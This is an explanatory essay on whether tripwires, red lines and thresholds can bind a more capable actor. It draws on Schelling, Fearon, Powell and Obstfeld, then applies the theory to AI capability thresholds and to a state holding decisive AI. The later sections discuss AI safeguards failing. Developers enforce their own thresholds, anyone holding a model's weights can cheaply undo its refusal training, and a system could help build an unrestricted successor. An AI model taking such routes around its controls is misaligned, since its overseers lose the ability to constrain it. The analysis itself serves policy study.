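# Whether tripwires and named thresholds can bind a much more capable actor to a commitment

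## What tripwires, red lines and thresholds are meant to do

In strategy, a tripwire is a small arrangement that people expect to set off a much larger response if somebody disturbs it. The textbook case is the Western garrison in Berlin. During the Cold War the United States, Britain and France held the western sectors of the city, well inside Soviet-controlled territory, with about 7,000 American soldiers and 12,000 Allied soldiers in all. They could not have stopped the Red Army. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling asked what so small a force could do and answered: "Bluntly, they can die." A Soviet attack would have had to go through them. With its honour and reputation at stake, the American government could not have gracefully let the matter rest, and a fight over part of one city would have started a process that neither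 side could be sure of controlling. Soviet leaders who foresaw this would leave West Berlin alone. This is how the tripwire is supposed to work, whether or not the allies stationed the troops for that purpose.

Diplomats have used declared red lines and treaty limits for a similar purpose, and since 2023 AI companies have used named levels of ability in their systems. In each case, someone relies on a small, easily recognised line to govern the conduct of an actor who may be far stronger than they are. The bound party is the actor whose conduct the commitment is meant to limit. The enforcer is whoever is meant to respond to a crossing, and may be a rival, an ally, the public, a court or the bound party itself.

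### The commitment problem

Two sides often want to rely on a promise but cannot, because one of them will later gain by breaking it. This is the commitment problem. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, illustrated it with a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but both men know that once free he will have every reason to go to the police, so an exchange that would benefit them both does not happen. Even a sincere promise does not solve this. The prisoner needs to ensure that betraying the kidnapper would harm him too, and Schelling suggests he might commit a crime in front of his captor, who could then blackmail him.

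So even a powerful actor can benefit from being easy to bind. Textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. A company that nobody could sue would have trouble borrowing money.

On this view, a commitment is credible if it changes what the committed party will want to do when the time comes. Schelling's example is a man who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows both figures and has no reason to believe him when he says he will go no higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with an outsider that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so his claim that he will go no higher is now true. Political scientists call this tying hands, which means arranging in advance to lose more by breaking one's word. A government can do this by staking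 its standing at home or abroad on a public commitment. The support or reputation a leader loses by breaking such a commitment is called an audience cost, and it serves the same purpose as the $5,000 forfeit.

Schelling also noticed that the bet is vulnerable because the seller can offer the outsider a modest sum to release the buyer. Such a commitment is only as reliable as the outsider's resistance to persuasion, and a very strong actor usually has a lot to persuade people with.

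A promise is self-enforcing when keeping it is in the interest of the party who made it, so that no higher authority has to compel it. Schelling imagines two people who will each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, but each fears that the other will cheat. If they split their gifts into many small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment at a time, and each has a reason to keep paying as long as the rest is still to come.

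Discretion makes such threats much weaker. Once the forbidden act has happened, punishment can no longer prevent it, and both sides would usually prefer to avoid the harm that punishment would do them. If the terms leave room for judgement, both sides will want to judge leniently, and the bound party can foresee this before it acts. Schelling therefore wanted threats tied to visible deeds, such as carrying weapons rather than using them, even if that made the line somewhat arbitrary.

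### Red lines, thresholds and if-then commitments

A red line is an act that someone publicly says they will respond to, or will never do themselves. On 22 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy declared that the United States would regard any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States, and would retaliate in full against the Soviet Union. Unlike the Berlin garrison, which put soldiers in the way, this threat was only verbal, and Schelling generally thought little of verbal threats. He observed that it conflicted with Kennedy's own policy of keeping responses proportionate to the provocation. Still, he thought that stating the threat must have made full-scale war after a single explosion somewhat more likely.

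A capability threshold is a named level of ability in an AI system that triggers stated safeguards or a halt. In 2024 OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, and promised to stop developing any model that still rated critical after safeguards. It has since revised that policy. An if-then commitment states both the condition and the required response: if a system can do X, safeguards Y must be in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gave an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that consumers can't easily get that help from it.

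Karnofsky calls the ability in the "if" half of an if-then commitment a tripwire capability, but the borrowed military term obscures a difference. An army that attacks West Berlin has to confront the garrison, so everybody finds out at once, whereas a model can pass a capability threshold without anyone noticing. Somebody has to design a test, run it, decide what the result means and act on it. Under a purely voluntary policy, that person works for the party the policy is supposed to bind.

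### Who is bound, and by whom

The same vocabulary serves for three arrangements that have rather little in common.

In one kind of commitment, a strong party promises to limit itself, as when an AI developer agrees to halt at a threshold or a corporation signs a contract. A court can enforce the contract, but the developer may answer only to its customers and the public, or only to its own management. In that last case, the managers who enforce the promise must give up whatever made breaking it attractive.

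A weak party may instead draw a line against a strong one. In April 1940 every Swiss soldier received an order in his service booklet saying that Switzerland would fight if anyone attacked, and that he was to treat any instruction to the contrary as enemy propaganda. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise against an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order, and to assume that any order to stop was false. Schelling, who reports both orders, thinks they were mostly meant for discipline and morale, though they could also have deterred an attack. In these cases the line binds the invader, and the small country's own army enforces it, though that army would suffer far more than the invader if it carried out the threat. A threat that would hurt its maker more can still work if the other side believes it, as when a pedestrian stops a truck by stepping in front of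 it.

The weak side must rely on leverage, which is whatever it can withhold from the stronger side or whatever harm it can inflict. Leverage can survive near-total defeat. The Isegoria blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints long passages from a later chapter of the same book, in which Schelling writes that Japan in 1945 had infinitely more to lose than the United States. But the Americans wanted a government that could order the garrisons on the Pacific islands to surrender, and only the Japanese could supply one.

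Berlin was a different kind of case, in which a strong protector tied itself to respond on a weak party's behalf. The United States was the enforcer and the Soviet Union the bound party, while the West Berliners who relied on the arrangement could not enforce it themselves. Such a protector has its own commitment problem, because when the moment comes it may not want to fight a large war over a small place. Schelling suggests that defence treaties between strong and weak states are best seen as a way of "surrendering an embarrassing freedom of choice." Sometimes the weak ally commits the protector. In the 1950s Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader on Taiwan, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an exposed island close to the mainland from which he could hardly have evacuated them under fire. The United States, which had never much wanted to defend the island, then had little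 choice but to help if the Communists attacked.

Most of the famous tripwires are of this protective kind, which limits what we can learn from them. The American garrison in Berlin was weak, but the United States was roughly a match for the Soviet Union. A company's promise to halt, or a small state's warning to a large one, may have no such power behind it. If the Berlin arrangement worked, that is evidence about other commitments only to the extent that a comparable enforcer backs them.

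### Exit and reinterpretation

Suppose a mining company promises the village downstream that it will never draw more than a tenth of the river. The company might later announce that the promise no longer applies. This is exit, which means openly leaving or revoking a commitment. Or it might reaffirm the promise every year but start to measure the tenth against the river's annual flow, spring floods included, and so take half the water in August. This is reinterpretation, which keeps the words of a commitment but changes what counts as crossing the line or what the promised response amounts to. The company might also take a little over a tenth one year and a little more the next, with each increase too small for the village to think a lawsuit worthwhile. Strategists call this salami tactics, an advance in steps each too small to be worth punishing. Schelling gives the example of a child who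 is told to stay out of the water and starts by dangling his feet in it.

Abandoning a commitment is at least conspicuous, and it has consequences. Schelling remarks that a commitment would be worthless from the start if a declaration could undo it without penalty, and a party that abandons one promise makes its others harder to believe. Those who draft a commitment can reduce that damage by writing in an exit beforehand. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments by AI companies might include an escape clause for when a rival that ignores such rules is close to building something more capable.

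Reinterpreting a commitment takes less effort and is harder to catch, and enforcers do it too. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, the Western powers had a vague obligation towards the city as a whole, which they read as not requiring them to knock the wall down. Schelling thinks the Soviets probably expected the West to choose a lenient reading of its duty over a dangerous one. The West had no such choice about the western sectors, which had a sharp boundary and soldiers inside it.

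### Why a small line might do more than its size suggests

A garrison that serves as a tripwire can deter an attack without making war certain. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, warned against thinking that a tripwire either works or does not, since the other side faces a range of probabilities. Suppose an attacker gains G if nobody responds and loses L if somebody does, and estimates the chance of a response at p. The attacker can expect a net gain only if (1 − p)G is greater than pL, that is, if p is below G/(G + L). If the attacker would lose 49 times as much in a wider war as it would gain from an unopposed attack, a 2 per cent chance of that war cancels the expected gain.

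By the same formula, a much stronger party is harder to deter, because an enforcer that can do less harm has to be more certain to respond. If the worst the enforcer can do is inflict a loss worth a quarter of the prize, the attacker still gains on average from attacking until the chance of a response reaches 80 per cent.

A clear line also helps people coordinate. It can serve as a focal point, an option that people choose because each expects the others to notice and choose it. In the passages that Isegoria reprints, Schelling asks why the armies of the Second World War left gas out of the fighting altogether when they might have settled on some limited use of it. Allowing "some gas" would have meant agreeing on how much, where and against whom. "No gas" avoided those questions, so enemies who could hardly negotiate could still arrive at it, each on condition that the other did too. A clear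 line helps enforcers in much the same way. If each of them would resist a violation only alongside others, they need to recognise the same event as the violation, and a clear line lets them do so without arguing about whether it has happened.

In 1956, however, Schelling himself advised that where harm builds up by degrees, it is better not to pick a critical amount and threaten punishment only beyond it. It may be impossible to define that point clearly enough to persuade anyone, and a threat of modest punishment for each step is easier to believe. Lines work best where a natural break already exists, as between using poison gas and not using it. If AI capabilities rise smoothly, a capability threshold has to impose a break where none exists, and people will argue about which side of it a given model is on.

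### What would count as binding

A line binds a party when it causes that party to give up something it wanted. It does not bind a party that never wanted the forbidden thing, or one that gave it up because it was too expensive. A line that only delays a party or forces it to take a harder route also binds, but more weakly.

An actor's keeping its promise is therefore poor evidence that the promise bound it, because nothing happens either when deterrence succeeds or when nobody was tempted. Schelling conceded this about his own examples, writing that the Russians need not have agreed that the Western alliance kept them out of Western Europe, "and no one can be sure." The doubt about Berlin has since grown. According to Poast and Reiter (2021), in *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough*, declassified records indicate that Moscow never intended to invade West Berlin,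 even in the crises of 1948–49 and 1958–61. If they are right, the decades of quiet around the garrison do not show that it bound anyone, even though it could have been a perfectly good tripwire. The non-use of nuclear weapons is somewhat better evidence. In his 2008 preface to *Arms and Influence*, Schelling counted five or six wars since 1945 in which one side had such weapons and did not use them, and at least some of those governments had a war to win. But the count does not show whether they held back out of respect for the line, fear of retaliation, or a judgement that the weapons would not have helped.

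Better evidence that a red line worked comes from records of what the bound party wanted, or from a retreat it would not otherwise have made. The Soviet Union could hardly claim in October 1962 that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. But it retreated after a naval blockade and the threat of stronger military action. The earlier American warnings, which had set the red line, did not stop it from putting the missiles there.

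## Theory: when a stronger party gains by keeping its word

Suppose that the bound party does want something on the far side of the line, and that its strength relative to the enforcer stays the same throughout. In a single encounter its choice depends on four quantities: g, what it gains by crossing; q, the chance that anyone detects the crossing; r, the chance that the enforcer then responds; and L, the loss that the response inflicts. The party can expect to lose q·r·L, so the line deters it if

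q·r·L > g.

This calculation differs slightly from the earlier one for Schelling's attacker, who lost the prize if anyone responded. Here the bound party keeps what it took and suffers the consequences afterwards.

Let g be 5, L be 20 and q be one half. If the enforcer responds to 40 per cent of the crossings it detects, the expected loss is 4, which is less than g, so crossing is worthwhile. If it responds to 60 per cent, the expected loss rises to 6 and crossing is no longer worthwhile.

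A more capable party facing the same line may have an advantage on every term. It can hide a crossing more easily, which lowers q. The enforcer has more to fear from its retaliation and more to gain from its bribes, which lowers r. It can shield itself from the response or do without whatever the enforcer withholds, which lowers L. Because the three terms multiply, lowering each by a fifth cuts the expected loss from 6 to about 3.1. If L alone falls from 20 to 10, the expected loss is only 5, equal to the gain, even if the enforcer is certain to respond. The gain g may also be larger, since a capable party can often do more with what it takes.

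Audience costs shrink in much the same way. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) imagine a United States whose AI systems give it a decisive advantage over every rival, and ask what could hold it to a promise not to threaten their survival. American voters might not want to punish a president for breaking his word to a foreign adversary, especially if the country profited. Foreign governments usually hold one another to account in later dealings, but a state that had outgrown the international system would have little to fear from this. Patell and Guest think some audience costs would remain, because prospering with a good name may be preferable to ruling the world as a tyrant, but they doubt these would be enough to hold the United States to its promise.

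### A relationship worth preserving

Many promises are tested repeatedly, so the bound party also has to consider what it would lose later by breaking its word. Let R be what it earns in each round while everyone keeps to the arrangement, T what it earns in the round when it breaks its word, and P what it earns in each later round, when the others no longer cooperate. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is what a unit of benefit due next round is worth to the party today. It is low if the party is impatient or thinks the relationship may soon end anyway.

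Keeping the promise for ever is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Breaking it now is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 10, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 7/9, or about 0.78. If the party broke its word, it would gain 7 once and lose 2 in every later round, so it must value the future enough for those discounted losses to total at least 7.

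The stronger party has less to lose by breaking its word if it has better prospects outside the arrangement. If P rises to 2.5, breaking its word loses it only half a unit per later round, and the threshold for patience rises to 0.93. If P reaches 3, the party does as well alone as in the arrangement, and no amount of patience will keep it to its word. A bigger temptation has less effect. Doubling T to 20 while leaving P at 1 raises the threshold only to 0.89.

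The formula does not include military or economic strength. An actor that could easily defeat its partners but needs their labour, business or consent has a low P and a good reason to be trustworthy. A much stronger party can therefore gain by keeping its word, and leverage matters more than relative strength. But stronger actors often depend less on their partners.

The formula also assumes that the others notice a breach at once and never forgive it. If they resume cooperation after three rounds, the party gains 7 from the breach and loses at most 6, so it breaks the promise however patient it is. Refusing to cooperate forever usually hurts those who refuse too, which tempts them to forgive.

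Even when the condition holds, it shows only that the parties could sustain the promise. In his lecture notes *Issues in Monetary Policy*, the economist Maurice Obstfeld raises this problem about governments that rely on reputation to keep inflation low. Under the folk theorem in game theory, sufficiently patient players in a repeated game can sustain a wide range of outcomes, depending on what each expects the others to punish. In Obstfeld's example, some of those outcomes have low inflation, and others are not far from what would happen if the government had promised nothing. The arithmetic alone does not help people settle on one of these outcomes, though a focal point may help them do so.

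### Will the enforcer respond?

In the single encounter r was a given number, but it depends on a choice the enforcer has yet to make. Schelling noticed that punishment loses its purpose once the act is done. Suppose the enforcer loses 4 from a crossing, and responding would lose it another 6 and recover only 1. The enforcer then does better by not responding, and a bound party that can work this out will treat r as zero and cross.

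The threat could still hold in one sense. If the bound party believes it, that party obeys and the enforcer never has to act. Neither side could then do better by changing its own plan while the other's stayed the same. The game theorist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, subgame perfection, which requires a player's plan to be its best choice at every point the game could reach, including points that nobody will reach if all goes as intended. One checks this by reasoning backwards from the last decision. The enforcer's threat fails this test because the enforcer would not want to carry it out. Patell and Guest point out that real adversaries may believe a commitment even if it fails the test, so such a threat can still be useful.

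An enforcer passes the test if the benefit of responding outweighs the net loss from doing so, here 5. It might pass if responding now would prevent two later crossings that would each cause it a loss of 4. Such an enforcer can be weak and still credible, as long as it expects the same party to return to the same line. It has no such reason to respond to a single, irreversible crossing, because by then there is nothing left to protect. This makes it hard to set a credible red line against a final act, such as the destruction of the enforcer itself.

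### Automatic responses

One remedy is to take the choice away from the enforcer. Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on tied hands, includes automatic response among the ways Schelling and others described to make threats credible. He illustrates it with the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, the 1964 film on which Schelling advised. On a signal of enemy attack, a computer sets off enough nuclear explosions to destroy humanity, and nobody can call it off, so r is 1 if the machine works.

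But deterrence then depends on how accurate the signal is. If the machine fires with probability q after a crossing and with probability f when nobody has crossed, a party that keeps its word still expects to lose f·L. Only the difference between the two risks gives it a reason to behave, so the condition becomes (q − f)·L > g. With the earlier figures, a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent leaves a deterrent of 8 against a gain of 5. At 30 per cent the deterrent falls to 4, which is less than the gain, so deterrence fails even if the enforcer never backs down.

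A milder version leaves people in charge but changes what happens if they do nothing. Patell and Guest cite the snapback clause in the 2015 United Nations resolution that endorsed the nuclear agreement with Iran. The process began only if a participant decided to notify the Security Council of a significant breach, but any participant could do so. UN sanctions would then return after a set period unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. This meant that the countries opposing sanctions had to win a vote and avoid a veto, which is ordinarily required of the countries seeking them.

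Patell and Guest also sketch penalties that might work against a far stronger state. Sensors that detected an American first strike could cut the power to crucial military data centres. Or the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control, using them remotely in peacetime, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if America broke its promise. Keeping the chips there indefinitely would avoid a weakness of ordinary escrow, in which a state gets its deposit back and can then attack. A strong state might still try to recover the chips by force, but it would have to attack its rival and the host at once, because the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival. The state could also build other systems outside the scheme. Patell and Guest call these ideas speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States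 would accept them today.

Reiter doubts that governments make such commitments even in easier cases. He argues that the Soviet Perimeter system, widely described as a doomsday machine, did not give computers the power to start a nuclear war. Leaders want to be able to stay out of the wrong war, and in the nuclear age they will give up a good deal of credibility to keep that freedom.

### Handing the decision to someone else

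A party can also delegate the decision to somebody who will want to do what it promised. Economists have developed this idea in most detail for inflation, where a government suffers because it cannot commit itself, even though it is far stronger than any individual worker.

In the model in Obstfeld's lecture notes, workers agree wages in advance based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, real wages fall, firms hire more people and output rises. The government wants output above its natural level, so it is tempted to promise stable prices and then create inflation. The workers know this, so they demand higher wages in advance, until inflation is so high that the government no longer wants to add to it.

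Without other shocks, expected inflation is (α/β)(y* − ȳ), where α is the extra output from each point of surprise inflation, β is how much the government minds inflation relative to missing its output target, and y* − ȳ is the gap between that target and natural output. If α is 1, β is one half and the gap is 2 points, inflation settles at 4 per cent, but output is the same as it would have been with stable prices. Obstfeld measures the government's loss as the squared shortfall in output plus β times squared inflation, which comes to 12 in this example. If the government could bind itself to zero inflation, its loss would be only 4. Workers cannot punish the government for breaking a promise, but they can all protect themselves in advance, which gives the government a reason to want to be bound.

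Obstfeld compares two forms of delegation. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In 1995 Carl Walsh proposed a contract that cuts the banker's pay if inflation is too high. Politicians might pressure Rogoff's banker or bribe her, as Schelling's house seller could buy off the outsider who held the bet. Walsh's contract works only if politicians can commit to paying exactly what it specifies, and politicians who could keep such a promise would need the contract less.

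### Tying hands and sinking costs

A party that keeps the power to decide can still arrange to suffer a loss if it breaks its promise, or spend something in advance to show that it is serious. The political scientist James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, called the first tying hands and the second sinking costs. Leaders who sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, do not get the money back whatever happens next. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes tying hands as a way to commit and sinking costs as a way to signal.

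In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either device, meaning that they never incur or create the cost and then back down when challenged. They do better on average by tying hands, although this brings a greater risk of war than sinking costs does. Many real actions combine the two devices. Slantchev (2005) observes in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilisation costs money whether or not war comes, but also makes victory more likely if it does, which changes what the leader will later want to do. Bluffing becomes possible once his model includes both effects.

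Fearon was writing about threats to fight. Patell and Guest reverse his model to show that sunk costs give less support to a strong party's promise to hold back. In their game, a state may be restrained or aggressive, and its rival cannot tell which. The state sends a costly signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack before the state gains overwhelming power. If the rival does not attack, the state gains that power and can choose whether to exploit it. Suppose an aggressive state would gain 50 from doing so. The rival learns little from seeing the state spend 10 in advance, because an aggressive state would also spend 10 to look harmless for a chance at 50. Once the state has the power, the 10 is already gone, and the choice is still between 50 and nothing.

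A forfeit of 60, imposed only if the promise is broken, removes the temptation to break it. In the basic version of their model, tying hands reassures the rival if and only if the forfeit is at least as large as the aggressive state's gain. Restrained and aggressive states then make the same promise, so the rival can't tell which kind it faces, but neither kind would gain by breaking the promise. A forfeit that large is hard to find. A smaller one may be enough for rivals who are less sure that the state could dominate them or would want to.

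If Reiter is right, governments prefer sinking costs, the less useful device, to tying their hands. He argues that they do so because sunk costs leave them free to stay out of a war, and that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language loose enough to allow this. He limits the argument to commitments to go to war, where a mistake could be catastrophic. Governments may be less reluctant to tie their hands against attacking, because doing so does not risk dragging them into someone else's war. They would still be giving up a great deal if the forbidden act were worth as much as Patell and Guest fear.

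### A rule with a costly override

In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann modelled a compromise between a rigid rule and complete discretion. The government appoints a central banker who is more averse to inflation than it is, but keeps the power to overrule or dismiss the banker if it accepts a penalty. The government is the bound party, and the banker is its enforcer. After a shock to the economy, the banker sets policy, and the government then decides whether an override is worth the penalty.

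If the government loses 2d² when inflation is d percentage points away from the rate it wants, and overriding the banker adds a loss of 8, she can set inflation up to two points from the government's preferred rate without being overridden. In an ordinary year the government wants 3 per cent inflation and she wants 1, so she sets 1 and the government leaves her alone. In a severe slump the government wants 8 per cent and she would prefer 3. She sets 6, because anything lower would provoke an override. The rule restrains the government in normal times and allows higher inflation in an emergency, and the government never uses its power to override her.

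A record with no overrides is therefore hard to interpret. If the penalty for an override were only 0.5, the banker could hold out for no more than half a point and would follow the government's wishes almost exactly. Outsiders would again see no override. A very strong party might face a penalty that small, and could then get nearly everything it wanted from a supposedly independent enforcer without breaking a rule.

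### When an escape clause helps

An escape clause lets the bound party out of its promise in exceptional circumstances. Suppose a party would usually gain 5 by breaking its word, but would gain 40 in an emergency. If the penalty for using the clause is 15, the party will use it only in emergencies. Others who see it accept the penalty can infer that something serious has happened, without concluding that its promises are worthless in ordinary times. The clause strengthens the promise, because without it the party might have refused to promise at all or broken its word in the first crisis. If the penalty is only 3, the party will leave in ordinary times too, and the promise no longer constrains it. A penalty of 15 would also be too low for a more capable party whose everyday gain was 20.

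Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, examined governments that fix their exchange rate but have an escape clause allowing them to devalue under stress. He found that a penalty spread over the whole of society will not generally lead policymakers to use the clause only when they should. The penalty has to fall on them personally, for example as lost political support or a salary cut that goes back to the public budget.

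Even the right penalty may not keep the policymaker to a fixed exchange rate, because the expectation of a devaluation can make one more likely. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages. Those wages cause unemployment as long as the exchange rate stays fixed, so a smaller shock is enough to make devaluation worth the penalty.

In one of Obstfeld's numerical examples, the same penalty can lead to either of two outcomes. In the better one the policymaker devalues in 13.5 per cent of periods and the loss is 1.902, compared with 2.162 under a permanently fixed rate. In the worse one he devalues in 44.6 per cent of periods and the loss is 2.653. (These figures compare each regime with ideal commitment. A loss of 1.902 is as bad as giving a government that can commit perfectly an economy whose shocks are 190 per cent larger.)

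A second example had three possible outcomes. The best had a loss of 0.867, compared with 1 under a fixed rate. In the worst, nearly every period ended in devaluation and the loss was 3.291, barely below the 3.359 under full discretion, where the policymaker makes no promise. The clause worked reliably only when the policymaker had little to gain from surprises and was fairly unwilling to give in to expectations of inflation. In that case there was only one possible outcome, and its loss of 0.256 was lower than under either a fixed rate or full discretion.

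Obstfeld suggests that when the risk of a bad outcome is substantial, it may be best to fix the exchange rate irrevocably, perhaps by imposing a prohibitive penalty on a policymaker who devalues. The penalty must be larger than anything he could gain by devaluing, and few enforcers can impose one that large on a very strong party.

Expectations could also undo the escape clause that Karnofsky suggested for AI companies. A rival's progress triggers the clause, and because that is partly beyond the developer's control, the clause is harder to abuse than one the developer could invoke at will. But if several developers adopt such clauses and each expects the others to abandon their commitments early, each has a reason to prepare to do the same. Rivals who notice these preparations will see that their own exit conditions are closer to being met.

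## Theory: promises by a party that is still growing stronger

A party that is growing stronger may later break a promise it would keep at today's balance of power, because the same penalties will deter it less. Those who rely on the promise have to decide whether to trust it before that happens.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight, since war is costly and some peaceful division would leave both sides better off. One reason is that governments exaggerate their resolve and hide their plans, so each side may misjudge the other. But war can also break out between states that understand each other perfectly, if one is about to become stronger and cannot bind itself not to exploit that strength.

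Suppose two states share a pie worth 1 in each of three periods, and the winner of a war gets the whole pie from then on. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.6 now but only 0.2 later, and fighting reduces its total payoff by 0.2 once. If it fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 3 − 0.2 = 1.6. If it keeps the peace, the rising state can give it at most the whole pie now, worth 1. From the second period on, the rising state sets the terms and will offer only enough to deter war, which would by then be worth 0.2 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the declining state. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2, so the declining state attacks at once. Experimenters have since tested this prediction in the laboratory.

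Both states could do better than war under a binding contract. If the contract gave the declining state 1.7 over the three periods, the rising state would keep 1.3, which is more than the 1.2 it can expect at most from a war. But the rising state would have to give at least 0.7 of the 1.7 after the balance had shifted, when it would need to give only 0.2 without the contract.

In this argument, the declining state fights to avoid the peace it would later have to accept, even though it does not expect an attack. It also does not need to think its rival is especially greedy, because any rising state would have the same reason to go back on the deal.

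### How fast the balance shifts

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism explains several kinds of conflict. War follows when the shift in power within one period is larger than what the two sides together would save by not fighting. In a simple version, where states are very patient and war destroys a fraction d of everything they are dividing, the declining side attacks if its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d). If war would destroy a fifth of the total, a jump of more than 25 percentage points is enough, but if it would destroy half, no jump is large enough. Because the condition depends on the shift within a single period, a rise that would cause a war if it came all at once may cause none if it is gradual.

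Powell also allows the rising state to concede more than the bare minimum. It can credibly offer anything up to the point where it would rather fight. In the example, the rising state could expect 1.6 from a war over the last two periods, minus its cost of fighting. If that cost is 0.1, it would fight rather than keep less than 1.5, which leaves up to 0.5 for the declining state. Peace is then worth up to 1.5 to the declining state, less than the 1.6 it would get from attacking now. If the cost is 0.2, peace can match war, and the declining state no longer has to attack.

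Fearon noticed that the declining state has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight later instead of accepting worse terms, its bargaining position would not collapse and it would have no reason to attack now. Such a commitment would be a tripwire, but even a perfectly credible one could not extract more than the rising state would concede to avoid war. With the same figures, the tripwire would have to secure 0.6 over the last two periods, three times what the declining state could otherwise get, and the rising state would concede that much only if its losses from war were at least 0.2.

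Fearon's main historical example is July 1914, when German leaders saw Russia's military power growing. Russian leaders might have liked to promise never to push hard enough in the Balkans to endanger Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. But a stronger Russia could have pushed harder, and Austria would have had to accept it, so Fearon thinks the promise was not even worth proposing. He does not say that this caused the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, and their fear of its growth made them more willing to take the risk.

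A concession can itself shift the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns believed he would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Powell restates a later model of Fearon's in which territory makes its owner stronger. If each slice of land changes the odds only slightly, the weaker side never fights. The stronger side keeps taking a little more, each time leaving its victim just indifferent between fighting and giving way. War becomes possible when a single slice, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds sharply. In this model, salami tactics work even against fully rational victims. This suggests that a line may go undefended when each step across it changes the odds only slightly, because resistance never becomes clearly better than one more concession.

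A rising state that foresees a preventive attack has a reason to give away some of its new strength. Fearon sees this motive in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Repeated dealings do less to prevent an attack. Two gunslingers may both prefer peace to a duel, but if each would most like to shoot the other in the back, expecting to meet many more times will not restrain them, because a dead victim cannot retaliate.

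### A state with decisive AI

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to states racing to build superintelligence. It argues that commitment problems in particular add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Patell and Guest ask whether an American promise not to threaten other states' survival could lower that risk.

One obstacle has been called the power-shift problem. A promise has to restrain the more powerful country that the United States would become, and a forfeit that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country whose economy AI had multiplied. How the United States behaves while other states can still constrain it is also weak evidence of how it would behave once they could not.

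The other obstacle is the type-shift problem. Signalling models usually assume that a state is restrained or aggressive and stays that way, but governments change, and so do their members' aims. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival that starts a preventive war loses c, while one that waits loses a larger amount V if the stronger state later attacks it. If a restrained state may become aggressive with probability p, the rival will wait only if pV is no more than c. A rival that would lose 20 in an early war and 100 in a later defeat will tolerate a risk of up to 20 per cent. It is hard to keep the risk that low for a promise meant to outlast several presidents.

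A government can attach four kinds of cost to its promise, and the useful ones depend on what it does later. Tying hands creates a cost of this kind, but a government incurs sunk costs whether or not it keeps its word. Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base, fall due in the future, but the government also pays them either way. It pays a reducible cost at the start and can later recover at least part of it by acting as it said it would. In the usual example, which concerns a threat, a government pays for bomb shelters in advance and recovers some of the money through lower losses if it goes to war.

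Spending money would show restraint only if the state got the money back by holding back, as with a deposit that an outsider returns only if the state keeps its promise. Such a deposit would work even without audience costs. But like any forfeit, it would have to match what an aggressive government expected to gain from breaking its promise, and keep its value as the country grew richer. Patell and Guest suggest, speculatively, that the United States might deposit prized historical artefacts, because AI would not make those more abundant.

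Changes to American law could also make the promise harder to break, though a determined president might read them narrowly. A 2014 bill that Congress did not pass aimed to involve Congress in decisions about significant armed conflicts, defined as combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last, or are expected to last, more than a week. A first strike with weapons that AI had helped design might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. A president could then launch it without breaking the law, evading the commitment by reinterpreting it.

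Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, which would make the forbidden act impossible or nearly impossible. A developer might build AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons, or that refuse to do so no matter who asks. Nobody yet knows how to make a system refuse reliably, and anyone who holds its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can cheaply undo the training that taught it to refuse. Rivals would need proof that the known systems were safe and that no secret data centre was running an unsafe one. A system with the guarantee might still do research that led to weapons, or help to build a successor without the guarantee. To prevent it from building such a successor, each generation would have to refuse to build the next unless it carried the same restriction. This would be very hard, and it might permanently lock in a badly chosen rule.

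Restrictions on the weapons themselves raise similar difficulties. Patell and Guest discuss Eric Drexler's idea of an active shield, a weapons system that can fire only in response to an attack. Its owner would have a reason to trick it into detecting a false attack, and an enemy would have a reason to hide a real one from it. A weapon that disables itself when it crosses into a rival's airspace only has to detect its own location, so this narrower promise is easier to check, though it rules out less.

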